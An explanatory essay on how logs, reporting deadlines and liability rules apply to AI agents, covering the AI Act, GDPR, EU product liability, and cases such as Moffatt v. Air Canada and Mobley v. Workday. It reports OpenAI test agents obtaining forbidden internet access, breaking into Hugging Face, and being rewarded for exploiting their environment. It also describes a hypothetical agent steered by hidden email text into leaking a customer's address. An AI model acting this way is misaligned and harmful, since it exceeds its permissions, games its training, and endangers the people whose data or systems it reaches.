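An agent's log doesn't need microsecond clocks, since a single model response takes seconds. The separate codes for decision and execution would be much more useful. In the support case, the log would have to distinguish the agent that wrote draft B, the employee who approved it and the harness that sent it. Under the duty to keep cancelled orders, the log would also have to keep the blocked draft A.

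Lawmakers can't simply copy the trading rules, because agents' actions vary far more than orders do. Every order has a price, a quantity and a side (buy or sell), but an agent may write an email and then edit a database. A fixed list of required fields could still cover those that all tool calls share, such as the arguments and any approval.

### Should the rules have waited?

The Omnibus's recitals say that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. Without them, a small supplier might pay lawyers to guess what Article 12 means, build a log based on that guess, and then have to rebuild it once the standards arrive.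 A premature standard could be worse, because companies might treat an incomplete list of fields as complete. A list written for the chatbots of 2023, for example, would probably have left out memory, compaction and delegation.

The European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the Omnibus for weakening key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted deeper simplification, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

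The case for early logging is that a company can convert a badly formatted log later but can't recover an event it never recorded. Early logs would also help standards writers see which fields investigators used. The microsecond delays that Shah and Kathrotia report suggest that logging itself adds little technical overhead, although storage, privacy safeguards and staff time add more.

These arguments justify delaying some duties more than others. Proving that a system's logging complies with Article 12 depends heavily on standards, so it was reasonable to delay that requirement. The delay is harder to justify for retention, because a deployer doesn't need a standard to keep for six months the logs its hiring agent already produces. The EU could have let the retention duty start in August 2026 and postponed the rest. Data-protection law would still have limited what companies keep.

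Requiring each company to keep its own agent logs would be much quicker than setting up a central database. The US Securities and Exchange Commission called for a single database to track orders across American markets in 2012, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020.

### The misdirected email

Suppose the support company is in the EU. Its agent sends the email on Monday 7 December 2026, and the recipient reports it at 9:00 the next morning. The main duties come from the GDPR, because sending one customer's details to another is a personal data breach.

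| Who | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Document the breach, its effects and the remedy | No fixed number of days |
| Company | Notify the data-protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 9:00 on Friday 11 December, 72 hours after learning of it |
| Company | Tell the customer whose data leaked, if the risk is high | Without undue delay |
| Supplier, if it handles the data for the company and discovers the breach | Tell the company | Without undue delay |
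| Company and supplier, under AI Act Articles 12, 19, 26, 72 and 73 | None, because the agent is not high-risk | None |
| Model developer, under the Code of Practice, SB 53 or RAISE | None, because the harm is far below the thresholds | None |

The company needs its log to write an adequate notice within the 72-hour deadline. Draft B shows what leaked, which helps the company judge the risk. Revealing an address to a stranger may do little harm, but it could endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. The notice should also estimate how many people the breach affected. Because the log lacks the database results, the company can't quickly tell whether the same fault exposed other customers. It can send what it knows by Friday and add the rest later.

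The AI Act would matter if the agent screened job applicants instead. Suppose a supplier launches such an agent in January 2028, and on 7 February it sends one applicant's assessment to another. The employer learns of this the next day and must tell the supplier immediately if it identifies the leak as a serious incident. The leak would count as one if it breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* lists privacy violations as an example, so the supplier would be wise to report by 23 February. The supplier and the employer would each have to keep the logs they control until at least 7 August. If the supplier had launched the agent in November 2027 and not changed its design since, the AI Act would impose none of these duties, but the employer would still have 72 hours to report the leak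 under the GDPR.

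## Who is held responsible: developers, deployers and users

Even if the support company meets every reporting deadline, that does not compensate the customer whose address leaked. To get compensation, the customer has to find a legally responsible defendant and prove a case against it, mostly from records that the possible defendants hold.

### Why the agent is not a defendant

Nobody can sue an agent, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. An agent also owns nothing, so it couldn't pay damages. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Companies are already artificial legal persons, and an agent with an insurance fund could in principle pay, but a firm could then run its riskiest work through an agent with almost no money. More than 150 experts objected to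 the proposal in an open letter in 2018, and by 2020 the Parliament had stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

In Australia, too, a parliamentary committee recommended on 24 November that the law be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task they would otherwise answer for (Neely, 2026, *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*).

### What a claimant has to prove

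The customer could use several legal routes. The details vary by country, but the main elements are similar.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty in the support case |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A binding promise, a breach and a resulting loss | The customer has no contract with the supplier or the model developer |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, harm, and a causal link | Showing what a careful company would have done, and that courts compensate this kind of harm |
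| Responsibility for another's acts | A wrong by an employee in the course of the job, or by someone acting with the defendant's authority | Software is not an employee, so the claimant has to identify a person or company that did wrong |
| Product liability | A defective product, harm of a recognised kind, and a causal link | A leaked address may not be a recognised kind of harm |
| Data protection (GDPR) | An infringement, damage, and a causal link | Distress over one email may earn little money |

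For a customer in the EU, the GDPR is probably the best route to compensation. Once the customer proves that the company infringed the GDPR and that the infringement caused them damage, the company has to pay unless it shows that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can count as damage.

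Contract law matters more when an agent buys or sells something. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A company therefore can't usually cancel an order just because its agent placed it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an automated transaction involves a mistake. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to automated trades in which a firm called B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had known of the mistake, the court asked what B2C2's programmer knew, because the software only followed fixed rules. An AI agent may agree to a price that no programmer considered. A court might then look at the instructions and limits the deployer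 gave the agent, but only if someone had recorded them. Neely describes a demonstration in which an agent could refund up to $25. An $18 refund went through, and software outside the model blocked one for $40. A log of those two events would be much better evidence of the agent's authority than the agent's own explanation.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision is from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

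In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligently made, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Air Canada argued that customers could find the right answer elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

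Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline relied on its terms of carriage without supplying a copy, so its contract defence failed. The airline also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight.

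In a comment to fellow law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. That criticism is fair, and other courts don't have to follow the decision. The result is still likely to be typical, because a company that publishes a wrong answer is in much the same position whether an employee or a program wrote it. But the case was easy to prove because the misleading statement was on the customer's own screen, so nobody needed to know how the chatbot had produced it.

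### Job applicants against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be liable for what its customers do with its product. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them. Rejections often arrived within minutes. He sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant.

US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another, and the claim is that Workday itself was the employers' agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let that theory proceed. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which Lin distinguished from applying an employer's criteria by rote. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid loopholes.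 Without the ruling, an employer could blame the supplier's software, and the supplier could reply that it isn't an employer.

A legal agent normally acts under the control of the party it serves, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that a right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. But customers have similar powers over nearly all business software, so this test alone would make nearly every supplier an agent. Chang would therefore also separate suppliers whose software carries weight in the decision from those that only provide a tool, such as a database without scoring. This second test mostly determines which suppliers count as agents, and applying it requires evidence of how much recruiters relied on the scores.

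The case expanded in May 2025, when Lin let older applicants across the country join a collective claim for age discrimination. In June 2026, she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from applicants outside the state, because it allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using signs such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

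The dispute is now largely about records. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the applicants' request to sue as a class and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. To belong, people must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Each employer chose whether to switch the features on, and the data Workday handed over doesn't include applicants' ages.

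Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak, since most job applications end in one of those two ways. A better test would be whether older applicants did worse where the features were on. A log of which feature scored each application and what the recruiter then did would help answer this, but applicants could not have kept one. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

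Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* notes that the court ordered Workday to produce its customer list, and warns that employers may still face claims later and that the companies may dispute which of them must reimburse the other.

Neither the chatbot nor the screening software is clearly an agent that plans its own steps and uses tools. Perplexity's shopping assistant is closer, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling on it concerned a hacking statute and did not decide who pays when such an assistant buys the wrong thing.

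### California's rule on autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defence similar to Air Canada's. If someone claims that AI caused them harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 leaves other defences available. A defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly to blame. The claimant must still prove negligence or whatever else the claim requires. In the support case, the supplier could argue that an attacker's hidden text caused the leak and that no reasonable filter would have caught that text, but not that "the model decided to send it". That last argument would seldom have succeeded anyway, so AB 316 probably changes few outcomes. It may shorten some lawsuits by moving them on to the design, permissions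 and instructions.

### Official action against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, state officials acted before any court had ruled on liability. In August 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In its letter, the coalition told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show it could run them responsibly (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data.

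California announced a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, issued a subpoena too (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

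OpenAI's own records will probably be the strongest evidence against it. A negligence claim depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and in May staff saw agents getting internet access they were forbidden to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when the intended tools didn't work. Several attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, so deleting them later would be much riskier for the company.

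The states' legal theories are less certain than the facts. Alabama is investigating under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, but most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. Product liability is a poor fit for an internal test for the same reason. If Hugging Face sued, negligence would seem a more natural claim.

### The EU's new product liability rules

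The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states apply it through their own laws. Claimants have to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. US courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

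A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning. A maker remains responsible for defects that arise from its own updates. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control becomes liable as if it were the maker.

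The misdirected email falls outside these rules. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to the recitals, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss doesn't create liability by itself.

Suppose instead that someone buys an agent in January 2027 to tidy a home computer, and it permanently deletes the family's photographs. The claim might proceed like this:

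1. The owner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the missing files and the agent's closing message.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile scattered logs into a usable document, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
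4. Once the owner establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the loss if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.
5. The developer may rebut either presumption, for instance with a trace showing that the owner approved the deletion.

The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The recitals apply the second presumption to products that lack a means of logging required by law. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a developer that ignores it may therefore have its product presumed defective in a claim for damages, in addition to being fined.

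Complete disclosure doesn't always help a claimant, because the developer might hand over a trace of 10,000 steps and a model whose behaviour nobody can fully explain. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. Experts will probably argue mainly about what counts as "excessively difficult" and "likely".

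The rules work less well when the developer never kept logs. A court can only order a developer to disclose evidence that exists, and most agents aren't high-risk systems, which must keep logs. The owner could still argue that the missing logs make proof excessively difficult, but would then have to show a likely defect without them. The directive would have been stronger with a presumption against any developer that sells an agent able to delete files and keeps no record of what it deletes.

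In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for discrimination or financial loss therefore still depend mainly on national fault rules, under which the claimant may have to explain how a system works internally when only the defendant can examine it.

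### Destroyed records in US courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a US federal court may do about lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept the records for a lawsuit it was in or expected, failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and cannot restore or replace them.

Suppose the support company normally deletes traces after 30 days.

| What happened to the trace | What the court may do |
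|---|---|
| The company deleted it on schedule, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit | Nothing under this rule |
| The customer threatened to sue on day 10, and nobody switched off the deletion | If the loss harms the customer's case, take steps to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion |
| An employee deleted it so that the customer could not use it | Presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the company |

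The severe measures in the last row require intent to deprive the other side of the evidence, so even gross negligence is not enough. State courts have their own rules, and New York's allow an adverse inference after negligent destruction.

To show intent, the customer needs a record of who or what triggered the deletion, when it happened, and, if a person triggered it, whether they knew of the complaint. A log store that records its own deletions can also help an honest company show that it had no such intent.

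The federal rule doesn't cover records the company never made. The tribunal in *Moffatt* was more generous to the claimant, because it drew its inference from the airline's failure to provide evidence without asking whether anyone had destroyed it. But people expect an airline to know its own fares. A company that never logged its database results could truthfully say it had nothing to provide.

### The misdirected email, three ways

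The customer sees the same email whatever caused the leak. Three versions of the case show how much a finding of responsibility depends on records the customer doesn't have.

| What went wrong | Main fault | Record that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier knew that hidden text in emails could steer the agent, and left the weakness in place | Agent developer | The dated report of the weakness, with the version history | The supplier |
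| The company gave the agent access to every customer's record when it needed only one order | Deployer | The history of permission changes, including who approved each one | The company, in its login server or administration console |
| The employee told the agent that customers had agreed to share their details, which was untrue | User | The task exactly as the employee gave it | Whoever hosts the harness log; the employee may have a copy |

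The full text of the incoming email shows whether it contained an attack. The supplier's ticket shows whether the supplier knew that such attacks worked, and a red-team report can show this too. The supplier will probably say that the attacker, a criminal, caused the leak, but that defence is weak if the missing protection should have stopped exactly this kind of attack.

To prove causation, the customer usually has to show that the leak would more likely than not have been avoided. A claim against the supplier concerns a missing fix, so the expert should run the original email with and without that fix. The invented rerun from the earlier investigation removed the hostile text instead, so its finding that the text accounted for about 83% of leaks doesn't show what the fix would have prevented. If the fix cut the leak rate only from 23% to 15%, it would have prevented about 35% of leaks,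 which is below one half. The customer could then lose on causation even after winning on the supplier's knowledge.

Suppose the supplier's guide recommended limiting the agent to one order at a time, but an administrator gave it wider access in April because staff found the limit annoying. The permission history would make the company's fault fairly clear. If the software arrived with full access switched on, the fault would lie largely with the supplier, so an investigator also needs the default settings for that version. A current screenshot of the permissions would be useless, because the company may have tightened them since the leak.

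The six-entry harness log in the support case doesn't contain the employee's misleading instruction. It starts when the agent reads the email, so the employee could deny having given the instruction, and the supplier could not prove otherwise from that log. The missing record might make little difference to the customer, because an employer is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and the company would still be the natural defendant. The record matters more to the employee, whose job may depend on it, and to the supplier. If a private individual had given the same instruction to a personal agent, no employer would be liable, and the individual might have to pay.

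All three faults could contribute to one leak. In many places, a customer could then recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, and that party would have to pursue the others for their shares. Some US states instead limit each defendant to its own share, so a customer who can't identify the supplier's part in the leak may lose the supplier's share of the compensation.

### How to divide responsibility

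Lawyers and economists have proposed several principles for deciding who should pay, and these give different answers in the three versions.

| Principle | Known weakness | Excessive permissions | Misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever had control | Supplier | Company | Employee, and so the company |
| Whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply | Supplier | Company | Company, or the supplier if an automatic check is cheap |
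| Strict liability for developers | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer of whoever must insure | Same | Same |

Assigning responsibility according to control matches most people's sense of fairness, but several parties control an agent at once. The model developer shapes the model's tendencies, the supplier writes the harness, the company sets permissions and the user chooses the task, but none of them chose to send that address to that customer.

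The **cheapest prevention** principle, which comes from the economic analysis of accidents and especially the work of Guido Calabresi, places a loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a supplier has 100 customer companies, and each expects three leaks a year at $2,000 per leak, for a total of $600,000 a year. A better filter would cost the supplier $50,000 a year and prevent 90% of the leaks, saving $540,000. Each company could instead pay a second reviewer $20,000 to prevent 95% of its own leaks, but this would save it only $5,700. The supplier should therefore build the filter, and the law should make the supplier bear the loss so that it has a reason to.

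US negligence law uses a related test from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about a drifting barge. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss:

```
B < P × L
```

Here, $50,000 is far below the $540,000 of expected harm the filter would prevent. Real disputes are harder because the parties disagree on the numbers. Estimating how often leaks happen takes logs from many deployments, but a single company sees only its own.

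Under **strict liability**, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for applying this rule to advanced AI. He would add punitive damages in cases that suggest a much larger disaster might have happened, because no court can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the developer or the courts. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove what a careful developer would have done. But in an ordinary case such as the excessive permissions, the supplier pays for harm caused by a setting it couldn't see, and the company has less reason to be careful. The argument is much stronger for developers' own experiments, like the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, where no deployer or user made any choices.

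**Compulsory insurance** makes it likely that someone can pay, as it does with cars. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and mandatory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with a liability limit of €2 million for death or injury. Insurance works best when insurers can set prices from past claims, but they have few claims involving agents, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands at once.

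For ordinary deployments, the best starting point seems to be to hold responsible the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and to require each party to keep records that would show what it could have prevented. Without that requirement, blame tends to fall on whichever party documented its choices most honestly.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) asks agent developers to design the logs and deployers to configure and protect them. Developers should also record the plans an agent rejected and let users inspect what the agent did for them, and deployers should connect the logs to alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent across companies.

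This guidance is sensible, and its last point covers work that two suppliers could otherwise leave to each other. But it is not law, and it doesn't make a party with poor logs liable for a leak. It also places few duties on the model developer, which in many deployments holds the only copy of the raw reasoning. A company can make the guidance binding by writing each duty into its contracts.

### Contracts and insurance

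Contracts often determine who ultimately bears a loss. A supplier may promise an indemnity, meaning it will reimburse the company for certain claims, but it will usually also cap its total liability, often at a year's fees. Suppose the leak costs the company $80,000 in compensation, legal fees and notices to customers, and the company pays the supplier $24,000 a year. With a cap of one year's fees, the company would bear $56,000 of the cost even if the supplier was entirely at fault.

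Such terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, so the supplier can't use its liability cap against the customer whose address leaked. The EU directive also forbids makers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. A small deployer has little power to negotiate a higher cap, but it may have more success with terms that cost the supplier less, such as keeping full traces for a year, handing them over within two days of a complaint and stopping deletion on request. The deployer needs this access because an indemnity for the supplier's faults is of little use if only the supplier has the evidence of them.

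Insurance can cover what remains, but insurers have grown wary. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A company's ordinary liability policy may therefore not cover its agent. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began arranging specialist policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

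Before paying a claim for poor performance, an insurer needs test results and logs that show how the agent performed before and after the policy began. After paying, it can usually take over the insured company's rights and pursue the supplier. Insurers could therefore do more for logging than voluntary guidance does, by charging less for agents with good records. They could also make matters worse if insured companies stop caring about small leaks.

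### The employee who pressed "approve"

Blame can also fall on the person closest to a failure, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human near an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

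In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and so deserved some of the blame, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself, a tedious job that nobody does well for long.

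In the support case, the person at risk of blame is employee 17, whose name is next to the approval of draft B. The log makes the employee look careless, because the draft contained someone else's address. To judge fairly, an investigator should also find out how many drafts the employee had to review that day, how often reviewers rejected one, and whether rejecting a draft caused them trouble. The investigator also needs to know what the review screen displayed, which may be recorded only in the supplier's version history. If the screen showed the draft without the order it answered, employee 17 had no way to tell that the address was wrong.
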